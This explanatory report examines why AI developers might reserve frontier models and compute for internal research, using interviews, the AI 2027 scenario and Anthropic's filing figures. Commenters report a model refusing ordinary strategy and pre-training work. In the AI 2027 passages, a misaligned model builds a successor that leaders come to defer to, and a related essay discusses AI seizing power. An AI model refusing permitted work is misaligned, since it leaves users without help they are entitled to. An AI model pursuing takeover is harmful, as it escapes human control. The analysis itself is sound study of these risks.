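# AI developers keeping their best models and computing power for their own research

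## How outsiders get access to frontier models, and why a developer might limit it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models of the day. They earn money by letting other people use their models. They also use the models in-house, a practice known as internal deployment, and much of that use goes into building the next model by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. A chip that is serving customers can't be used for research at the same time, so the better a model becomes at research, the more its owner gives up by selling time on it. Economists call this an opportunity cost. If it grows large enough, the developer has a reason to keep its best model to itself.

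Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by late 2026 people inside both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Her sources gave safety as the reason, not chips. A company can have several reasons to hold a model back, and they are hard to tell apart without some idea of how developers make and sell models.

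### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and attempts that pass a test receive a reward, which makes similar attempts more likely.

Surprisingly little of a developer's research compute (the chips and chip time that go to training, experiments and the developer's own use of its models) is used for the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only a tenth of it on those final runs. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial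 training data and other research. At two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, final runs took about 12% (Z.ai) and 23% (MiniMax). A research team with more chips can try more ideas, so a developer can nearly always find a research use for chips it takes away from customers.

Running a finished model is called inference, and the chips and chip time that it takes for customers are serving compute. The model handles text in tokens, fragments of a word or so. It first processes everything the customer has sent, then produces the answer one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Each customer sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. For every step of the answer the rack has to move all the weights, some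 500 gigabytes, out of memory. Over 1,000 steps that takes about 868 milliseconds, however many customers share the rack. Each customer then adds roughly 0.5 milliseconds of data movement and 1.5 milliseconds of calculation. The chips can move data and calculate at the same time, so a batch of B customers takes whichever is longer:

868 + 0.5B milliseconds, or 1.5B milliseconds.

The two are equal at about 870 customers. Below that number, an extra customer takes up little more of the rack's time, because the weights have to move anyway. Above it, each extra customer takes another 1.5 milliseconds of the whole rack's time, which could have gone to an experiment. Real hardware does worse, and calibration against actual tests cut the estimated output by more than a third. Long requests take far more computing time. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session, the world's stock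 of these chips could produce about a fortieth as many tokens per second as it could with 8,000.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, after using the larger share for research in 2024.

### The routes to a model

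Most people use frontier models through an app such as ChatGPT, either free or by subscription. A subscription has a flat monthly fee ($20 for ChatGPT Plus, $200 for Pro), and developers cap its use because heavy users pay no more than light ones. Software firms and researchers tend to use the API, which connects their own programs to the developer's model and usually bills by the token. In May 2026, a million tokens of output cost $4 on Kimi K2.6 and about $30 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

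Cloud companies also resell access. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models for its Copilot products and for an API on its Azure cloud, according to Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending. Microsoft presumably pays to run those copies, so its customers need not compete directly with OpenAI's researchers for chips.

The narrowest route is a restricted release, in which only selected partners or vetted users get the model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, this way in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then preparing a similar model for a small set of companies in its "Trusted Access for Cyber" programme. A developer can also open the routes at different times. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2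 Sol on 17 November 2026 for professional use and integration into other products, and added a version of Sol for everyday conversation to ChatGPT six days later.

Outsiders may have testing access, which is permission to evaluate a model, for instance to measure whether it can break into computers, or working access, which is permission to use it for their own work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws a related distinction between governments that want to assess a model before anyone else sees it, independent evaluators who test its safety, and security practitioners who need it to find weaknesses. An organisation may have plenty of testing access but no working access. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual refusals for an evaluation before release, but that does not show that METR could use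 the model to speed up its own research.

Outsiders who do forecasting and policy analysis mainly need access to models as tools for their work. Nonprofits forecasting AI progress, foundations deciding on grants and government offices writing AI policy can use a strong model to find and explain papers, check an argument, or write the code behind a projection. A researcher at Forethought, which studies how societies should prepare for advanced AI, described using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to review documents and think through problems. Others build tools on top of the models to help people weigh evidence or negotiate, and some want help with the technical problems of a future agreement to slow AI down, such as detecting hidden data centres.

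### Five ways an access gap can open

*Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses "model access gap" to mean the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what outsiders can use. The post focuses on safety researchers, auditors and similar groups rather than the general public, but the five mechanisms it describes apply to any customer. Nardo lists them in order of expected harm, from most to least.

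The first way a developer can limit access is to never offer its best model, or to offer it only to a few partners such as the military. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it. But a developer may withhold a model for reasons other than hoarding. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

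Delayed access also puts outsiders at a disadvantage, and the size of that disadvantage depends on how quickly models improve. Nardo argues that until 2026, a lag of a few weeks between internal use and release hardly mattered because each model was only a little better than the last. Let U(t) be the uplift from the best model at time t, meaning how many times faster work goes with the model than without it. An outsider who is δ months behind works with U(t − δ), so the insider's advantage is U(t) / U(t − δ). If uplift doubles every six months, a three-month lag gives insiders an advantage of about 1.4 times, both now and in five years. If the doublings come faster and faster, as Nardo expects, the advantage from the same lag grows each year. Nardo guesses that the gap could widen from twofold to sixtyfold.

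Safeguards are the refusals and filters that stop a released model from helping with certain tasks, and they may not apply to the developer's own staff. Nardo expected them to matter little, but several people who replied to the post disagreed. The Forethought researcher said that Fable blocked ordinary strategy work "reasonably often", and another commenter got refusals on harmless small-scale work involving pre-training. A third, however, had used Fable for about two million tokens of research on models' inner workings without trouble. These are anecdotes, but paying customers also complained to Anthropic, and by September the company was trying to loosen some of the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Vetted security researchers can apply to have the cyber filters relaxed, but one commenter knew of no such programme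 for the filters on AI research.

High prices and rate limits can put a model out of reach even when it is on sale to everyone. Nardo expects prices to rise as models need more chips and the opportunity cost of those chips increases, but believes philanthropic funders could pay if developers sold access without a markup. That condition is doubtful, because a developer whose chips earn more in research has little reason to sell at cost.

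Outsiders often cannot fine-tune the best internal models, which means training them further on their own examples, while staff can. Nardo ranks this as the least important of the limits on outsiders because a model that the developer has tuned for its own tasks should also do well on similar ones. The argument is weaker for policy analysis and conceptual research, which are less like a developer's daily work, and Nardo grants that outsiders in those fields may gain less from the same model. One reply argued that fine-tuning and a view of the model's internals matter much more to people who study models.

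### Which model to offer, and how much to serve

A developer decides which model outsiders may use and, separately, how much compute to spend on serving them. Distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, shows why these decisions are separate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a routine way for frontier developers to make smaller versions of their own models for customers. A developer can therefore keep its strongest model private, use it to train a smaller one, and serve the smaller one on the same chips as before. The public then loses access to the best model, but the developer's researchers gain no chips. A developer can also sell its best model to anyone but ration its use. Anthropic has cut its usage quotas at peak hours to manage demand.

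Withholding a model is weak evidence of a chip shortage. A company that is short of chips can raise its price until the remaining customers pay more than the chip time is worth to its researchers. A chip shortage alone would justify withholding the model entirely only if hardly anyone would pay that much.

Developers also have strong reasons to sell. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that a model earns good margins only while it is at the frontier, so each week of delay leaves a developer less time to recover its costs. He adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved companies. When a reader asked how a developer could keep its revenue growing without releasing better models, Nardo answered that it could sell existing models more widely, show the new ones privately to investors, take government money, or earn from the models in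 some way other than selling tokens. Even so, Nardo gave perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale.

### Four motives and their traces

The most direct reason for a developer to limit outside access is that computing power is scarce, and whatever serves customers can't be used for research. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold, though it called the comparison highly uncertain. It expected prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to shift to smaller ones. An individual company can still get more computing power, because Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers use a minority of the world's AI chips, and they can rent more if they outbid others.

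A developer might limit access to stop rivals from distilling its model, which means training their own models on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to a different set of developers that included Alibaba and Z.ai. Anthropic is an interested party, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Z.ai's plans who blamed the delay of its next flagship partly on better defences against distillation. If that is right, a developer can hinder copying while still selling access. Withholding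 the model is a surer defence because it gives rivals no answers to train on.

Developers were limiting access to models for safety reasons before the chip shortage. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2 because of fears about misinformation, which Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls overblown in hindsight. Government pressure is a newer reason to limit access. Nardo wrote in mid-2026 that officials would make it increasingly difficult to release models, and a commenter believed that outside researchers might now need government approval to use an unreleased one.

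| Motive | What one would expect to see | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute | Tighter usage limits, higher prices, smaller models for most customers; anyone who pays enough still gets in | More chips, or cheaper ways to run the model |
| Competition and distillation | Non-release, or access for selected users that shuts out rivals; hidden step-by-step reasoning | Rivals reaching the same level by themselves |
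| Safety | Non-release, or release to vetted users; refusals on particular subjects | Safeguards that the developer trusts |
| Government pressure | Non-release, or a list of users that officials accept, perhaps by nationality | A change of policy |

Real cases can fit more than one row. Serving fifty selected partners takes far fewer chips than serving fifty million customers, so a company that restricts a release for safety also saves compute, whether or not it planned to. Timing helps to separate the reasons, because a limit was probably about chips if it ends when a new data centre opens, and probably not if it ends when new filters are ready. A company's own explanation deserves some skepticism, since calling a model too dangerous to release is better publicity than admitting to a shortage of chips.

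## What researchers and scenario writers predicted in 2025

Before the restricted releases of 2026, several researchers and writers expected developers to keep their best models for their own work. They gave scarce compute as one reason, but seldom as the first.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, faster each time. The team found seven participants by searching the academic literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts or the recommendations of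 earlier participants. Seven participants worked at a frontier company, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked participants whether, if AI systems could greatly speed up AI research, organisations would release those systems or keep them internal. By "internal", participants generally meant that the public and paying customers wouldn't get the model, though a government might.

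Severin Field, the lead author, read the transcripts and sorted the recurring arguments into categories by himself, so nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed with him. The team used Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, to classify each person's overall position. They gave it one anonymised transcript at a time and told it to mark the speaker as expecting internal use, expecting public release, uncertain, or expressing no clear view.

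The paper gives two counts that don't quite match. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research ability for their own use. In the classified answers, 20 people took a clear position. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave conditional answers, for example that it would vary by company. Even if all six conditional answers counted as "internal", the total would be only 16. The 17 presumably comes from a looser reading of the interviews, so I put more weight on the classified answers.

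Competition was the most common reason participants gave for expecting companies to hold models back. In 12 interviews, they said that selling a model that speeds up research would speed up rivals too. Participants cited limited compute in 10 interviews and, in six, fears that the technology would spread to people who might copy or misuse it. One PhD student expected companies to keep a large model to themselves and sell cheaper models distilled from it, both because the large one would be uneconomical to serve and because rivals could distil it themselves.

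A research scientist who had left a frontier company suggested that "$100,000 in compute resources might be worth $1,000,000" of AI researchers' salaries. If that is right, a developer would have to charge about $1 million for that computing power to gain more from selling it than from keeping it. Few customers would pay that, because few of them employ people as expensive as AI researchers. But the scientist offered the figure as an illustration, and it holds only while the company is short of research labour. Once a developer has enough AI systems doing research to fill its data centres with experiments, running another $100,000 worth of them adds little.

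Financial pressure was the main reason participants gave for expecting public release. It came up in 10 interviews, as often as limited compute did. A startup founder said that companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that investors want to see revenue grow. In four interviews, participants argued that customers in other fields know things an AI developer doesn't and will find valuable uses for a model that the developer would miss. This is the best reply to the $100,000 remark, because a developer deciding whether to sell needs only enough customers who value the chip time highly, even if the average customer doesn't. Participants also discussed differences between companies, such as Meta's habit of publishing its models, in six interviews, and the difficulty of keeping anything secret for long in three.

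Interviewees also raised government intervention as a force against secrecy in seven interviews. One researcher at a frontier company predicted that if a developer kept such a system to itself, "the FBI would raid them". Others expected milder measures, such as required evaluations and access for government agencies. None of these interventions would necessarily make a model public, and in 2026 the US government held back the public release of GPT-5.6.

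The counts show how many interviews touched on an argument, which is weak evidence of how much weight anyone gave it. Nor can the study show what share of AI researchers expected models to stay internal. Even in a random sample, ten out of 20 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%. This sample wasn't random, because the search terms favoured people who had already written about self-improving AI, and some of the contacts came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Field and colleagues claim no consensus. Earlier in the conversation, the interviewer had also asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company keeps its best models, and summarised it for those who hadn't, so the answers are not fully independent of the scenario. The study is better evidence about participants' reasons. By September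 2025, people close to the work had an argument for withholding models based on computing power and a financial argument against it.

### The gap between internal and public models in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI employee), Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads its rivals by three to nine months. At first OpenBrain behaves much as real developers did. It uses a model called Agent-1 in-house, which speeds up its algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more chips) by 50%. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026, once rivals have caught up with its previous public model, and later that year sells a version that costs a tenth as much.

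The pattern breaks in January 2027, when Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress and the company decides not to release it. OpenBrain says the model is too dangerous, because tests suggest it could hack into servers and copy itself, but the narrator adds that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research. Agent-3, finished in March, also stays in-house. In July, trailing American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. The public first learns of the next model, Agent-4, from a leak in October.

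In the AI 2027 scenario, a few dozen US officials know what Agent-2 can do from the start. The British government's AI testing institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as external release, so the institute doesn't get to see Agent-2.

By mid-2027 even a short delay leaves outsiders a long way behind. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, puts the company's algorithmic progress at an average of 4 times its unassisted speed in the first quarter of 2027 and 10 times in the second. Someone who is still using a January model at the end of June has therefore missed

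3 × 4 + 3 × 10 = 42 months

of algorithmic progress at the old pace, or three and a half years' worth. The overall gap is smaller, because about half of AI progress comes from more compute, which grows at its normal rate.

The supplement also estimates how a leading developer would divide its compute, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
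|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total compute, in H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

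In this forecast, the share of OpenBrain's compute that serves customers falls by more than half, partly because the company delays its frontier releases in 2027 to use the models for its own research. But its total compute grows sixtyfold, so the amount serving customers still rises, from roughly 80,000 chips to about 2 million. Running the AI systems that do the research never takes more than 6% of the chips. Experiments take far more, because these systems produce ideas faster than the company can test them. If OpenBrain served fewer customers, it would mostly use the freed chips for experiments.

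The forecast did poorly for 2025, the only year for which outsiders have since made estimates. It gave customers 30% of the leading developer's compute, while Epoch AI later estimated a roughly even split for OpenAI. The two estimates may classify some uses differently, and in the forecast, the customers' share doesn't fall much until 2027. The forecast's section on compute use is also labeled a best guess, not an informed forecast. The scenario writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median estimates were later.

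Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, nine months before OpenBrain's fictional decision and for similar stated reasons. The similarity doesn't show that Anthropic had the motive the story gives OpenBrain. A narrator can tell readers that a company's safety concerns are a pretext, but outsiders have to judge a real company by its statements and behaviour.

### The argument against delaying public release

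The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, returned to the subject in mid-2026, when Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for four months. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), by a member of the group, argues that holding a model back for safety can make the world less safe if the company keeps using it internally.

The argument is that testing a model just before its public release is too late to stop AI systems from seizing power, either for their own goals or on behalf of a few people. A company first uses a new model in-house to do AI research and help build a stronger successor. The successor's goals depend on the model that built it, so they may already be dangerous before the test. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it has both the ability and the desire. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned Agent-4 builds Agent-5 during late 2027, and by December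 company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, so a safety test before a later public release would not help.

Delaying public release also has drawbacks. Fewer people see what the systems can do, so governments and the public have less time to react, and power concentrates in the company. Outsiders lose tools for their own work, including safety research. The author thinks that releasing a model only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release, and recommends not delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. In a footnote, the author proposes reversing normal practice for models that can nearly automate AI research, so that the public gets the model before the company uses it for research.

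The author concedes that delaying public release probably reduces the short-term risk of people using a model to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also need access. In the longer run the author expects delay to do harm, since a society that has seen only weak models will be less prepared for a sudden jump. Another objection is that public release helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or distil it. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" but still guesses that the benefits of release outweigh it.

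The argument depends largely on how quickly AI takes over AI research. If a model only modestly helps its developer's staff, its internal use has little effect on what later systems are like, and preventing misuse becomes a better reason to delay public release. The argument also leaves out chips. Serving the public would take compute away from internal research and slow the stage that worries the author most, but the revenue would pay for more chips later, so the net effect isn't obvious.

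For the same reason, the author is wary of laws that apply when a company releases a model. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they publicly deploy a frontier model. Such rules could widen the gap by slowing release while internal use continues. The author holds this view tentatively and thinks it could easily change.

### Could a company keep an intelligence explosion secret?

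*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a company could automate its own research and race ahead without the rest of the world noticing. It discusses what a company would do if an intelligence explosion happened, but doesn't argue that one will happen soon.

The author observes that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones, then lists reasons this could change. The only reason that has much to do with the best use of compute is that a company whose models can do research would care less about selling its newest system to millions of people. Its government might want the technology for national security and insist on secrecy, or the company might hide its progress to avoid a government takeover. Secrecy could also protect the model from theft, keep competitors from redoubling their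 efforts, and avoid a public panic that might lead officials to shut the project down.

Secrecy normally gets harder as more people join a project. The author argues that this changes when most of the workers are AI systems, because a company can monitor everything they do, erase their memories and stop them from leaving. A small group of scientists could direct thousands of them, while other employees know only their own part of the work. An employee who spoke out might not be believed, since the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

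Raising money is a harder problem, because investors reward user growth and revenue. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost anything from $70 million to $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have financed projects of that size, including the Channel Tunnel, at about $21 billion in today's money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia, at $54 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But people who invested in the Channel Tunnel knew what they were paying for. A secretive AI company would have to either hide its most valuable asset from investors or show it to them and risk a leak.

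One suggestion from 2025 is that an AI company far ahead of its rivals could distil a small model that matches the best public ones, sell access to it cheaply, and keep most of its compute for research without customers noticing. It could also offer limited access to its best models to firms that profit heavily from each skilled worker, such as quantitative traders, or compete with those firms directly. Suspicious outsiders could try to work out whether the company has more chips than it needs to serve its customers, but they would have to know how much compute its public models use.

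Even so, the author considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Several things stand in the way:

- Developers may need the data from customers' conversations to train strong models.
- Foreign intelligence services would probably find out, which weakens a government's case for secrecy.
- Employees might leak.
- Data centres and their power supply are hard to hide.
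- Companies have to keep raising capital, which is easier when they build in public.

The author thinks none of these objections is decisive. The data centre objection is weaker than it seems, because a data centre running secret AI researchers looks much the same from outside as one serving a chatbot.

A commenter doubted that the best model would be worth so much more than the others, pointing out that cheap models can already do much of the work of expensive ones and that following a step or two behind the leader costs far less than leading. If so, a company would earn less from a secret lead than the essay assumes, and would have less reason to give up customers for it.

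### How long models stayed internal before 2026

Up to 2025, there was little sign that developers were holding models back for longer. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. It said it had spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement. According to *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for 10 months.

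The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are less certain. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the model had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, but he didn't specify whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the improved one released that October. If he meant the June version, Anthropic would have kept it for two to five months before release, less time than OpenAI had kept GPT-4. If he meant the October version, the interval would have been six to nine months, about the same as for GPT-4.

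These intervals are too few and too loosely defined to establish a trend. One starts at the end of pre-training, another starts at an unspecified point in training, and a third covers a period of secrecy. A developer that spends longer on reinforcement learning will also appear to be holding back a finished model when it is still working on it. Redwood Research says companies now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing, and attributes this to growing competition. Competition also drives the release of Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini in the scenario.

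The 2025 predictions therefore depended on the pattern changing once models could do a large share of the research. The old record can't show whether that will happen. Outsiders could also fall further behind even if the intervals don't lengthen. Nardo made this point, and it also appears in the secrecy essay.

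## Anthropic's share prospectus and the value of a chip

In 2025, AI researchers disagreed about whether a developer's chips would be worth more in research or in sales, and no frontier developer had published accounts that might settle the question. Anthropic published the first on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it offers shares to the public. It added its third-quarter results on 2 November. On 10 November it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The 2026 figures are unaudited, but they are more reliable than claims in a company blog post because investors can sue over false statements in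 a prospectus.

### Where the compute went

The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, using figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Revenue, total compute and the cost of serving paying customers are Anthropic's own figures. Tom's Hardware estimated the most that free use of Claude could have cost. Subtracting the costs of paid and free use from total compute gives a minimum for Anthropic's own work.

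| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Total compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% |

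Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on compute as a year earlier, and most of the increase went to its own work. Of the extra $6.6 billion, it spent about $4.7 billion on training, research and internal use, and $1.4 billion on serving paying customers. The share of compute spending that went to serving outside users, both paying and free, fell from roughly half to about a third.

Press accounts of the split differ. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put research compute at $9.7 billion, which is more than Anthropic spent on all compute. The figure is probably Anthropic's total research and development expense, including salaries.

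Anthropic's split is close to the 28% for customers that the supplement to *AI 2027* had forecast for 2026.

Although paying customers got a smaller share of its compute, Anthropic still spent 2.3 times as much on them as it had a year before. But it told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It manages compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool. So Anthropic had customers it couldn't fully serve while at least two thirds of its compute went to its own work. This is consistent with research already being worth more to the company than the extra sales, although there are more ordinary explanations.

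### OpenAI's side of the comparison

OpenAI has also filed for a share sale, but confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the sale won't happen in 2026. Outsiders instead have an audited statement for 2025, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter series on the two companies' finances, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft.

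Those totals don't show how OpenAI divided its chips. The best available figure is still Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly even split between research and serving users in 2025. Anthropic's split was similar in the first half of that year if free users are included. It is unknown whether OpenAI then moved towards research as sharply as Anthropic did.

It might not have, because ChatGPT has a very large number of users who pay little or nothing, and they need chips too. OpenAI also got less revenue from its compute than Anthropic later did. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that put OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion, which works out to about 80 cents of revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic took in 40 cents per dollar in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

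### The opportunity cost of a chip

Ben Thompson made the general argument in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published in his technology business newsletter, Stratechery, a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. A factory has to buy more raw material for each extra widget, and the cost of that material sets a floor under the price. An AI company has almost no cost of this kind, because its product is digital and the electricity a chip uses costs a fraction of what the chip did. Anyone who has AI chips will therefore run them all the time and only has to decide what to run, so the cost that matters is the opportunity cost of using them for one thing rather than another.

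Thompson's example is Microsoft, which had missed investors' expectations for growth at Azure, its cloud business. Amy Hood, the finance chief, told analysts that growth would have been above 40% if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft supplied its own Copilot products first, then its research teams, and gave Azure's customers the rest. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the company's own products have higher margins and keep their customers longer. So at least one large company has openly put its own use of chips, including for research, ahead of customers who were ready to pay.

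Thompson thought that Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos. It was already short of compute for the models it was selling, and offering a larger one to subscribers on flat monthly fees would have made the shortage worse. He also thought that limiting access would hinder distillation and let Anthropic keep charging more. In his account, though, the chips that Mythos would have used were mostly needed for other customers. A developer that limits a new model to keep serving the old ones is still selling as much as it can. Whether it would prefer to use its chips for research depends on how much the research is worth compared with the sales.

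### A break-even rule

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, C, and uses x of it for research. Let V(x) be the value of the research and P(C − x) the profit from selling the rest. The developer gains by moving one more dollar's worth of compute from sales to research as long as

V′(x) > P′(C − x),

where the dash means the change brought about by the last dollar's worth. When the two sides are equal, it should stop. The total value of research doesn't matter here. A developer may think that its research is worth far more than its sales and still have no reason to take another chip from a customer, because it has already run the most promising experiments and the next one matters less.

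Anthropic's accounts give a rough figure for the right-hand side. In the first half of 2026, customers paid

$16.29 billion / $2.38 billion ≈ $6.80

for every dollar that Anthropic spent on serving them. The compute costs the same whichever way Anthropic uses it. If it moves a dollar's worth to research, it loses the $6.80 and saves only the other expenses that go with a sale. Most of those are fees to cloud companies, which resell Claude to their own customers. Sales, marketing and partner costs came to $3.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Subtracting them from revenue brings the loss down to about $5.50 per dollar of serving compute.

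The figure may be lower still, because cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue and Epoch AI counts the chips they use to run Claude separately from Anthropic's own. If none of that computing appears in Anthropic's serving costs, the $2.38 billion was spent entirely on serving customers who bought directly, and they paid about $3.60 for each dollar of it.

On these averages, an extra dollar of research compute has to be worth between $3.60 and $6.80 to justify turning customers away. A year earlier, the figure was at most $1.14, because Anthropic's customers paid barely more than it cost to serve them. AI systems became much better at research in that year, but turning customers away also came to mean giving up much more revenue per dollar of compute.

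Some people close to the work think research would clear this bar. The scientist who guessed in 2025 that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries was proposing a return of ten to one. But that return lasts only until AI systems have taken over the staff's work, and the accounts suggest that this would take little compute. If Anthropic's total research and development expense was $9.7 billion and at least $5.93 billion of it was compute, at most $3.8 billion was left for salaries and everything else. At ten to one, AI systems could do all of that work with $380 million of compute, about 4% of what Anthropic used. Any compute beyond that would go to additional research, and nobody has published an estimate of what the next experiment is worth.

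Anthropic would also gain little compute by cutting off its customers. If it had stopped serving everyone in the first half of 2026, free users included, it would have had about 50% more compute for its own work and would have lost $16.3 billion in revenue. Its research compute grew about fivefold in a year, so three months of growth at that rate would have brought the same increase.

### What the averages hide

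The $6.80 is an average over all customers, and a developer would turn away the ones who pay least first. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that pay by use. Most of the rest presumably came from subscribers on flat monthly fees. Anthropic earns nothing extra when a heavy subscriber sends another long request, and it loses nothing by refusing the request unless the subscriber cancels. Free users bring in no revenue directly. The chips that serve subscribers and free users might be worth more in research even if an experiment returned only a dollar or two per dollar of compute. So Anthropic could be turning some demand away for good economic reasons even if every business that pays by the token is still worth serving.

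The timing of chip purchases also distorts the average. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had ordered many of the chips it used in early 2026 at a time when its revenue was a small fraction of what it became. Demand then exceeded supply, and revenue per dollar of compute rose sharply. Anthropic told investors that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to match it.

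In the third quarter, revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.71. The extra $4.3 billion of compute came with only $5.4 billion of extra revenue, or about $1.26 per dollar. This is also a poor measure of what the next customer is worth, because the $4.3 billion includes research, but it suggests that the first-half average was unusually high.

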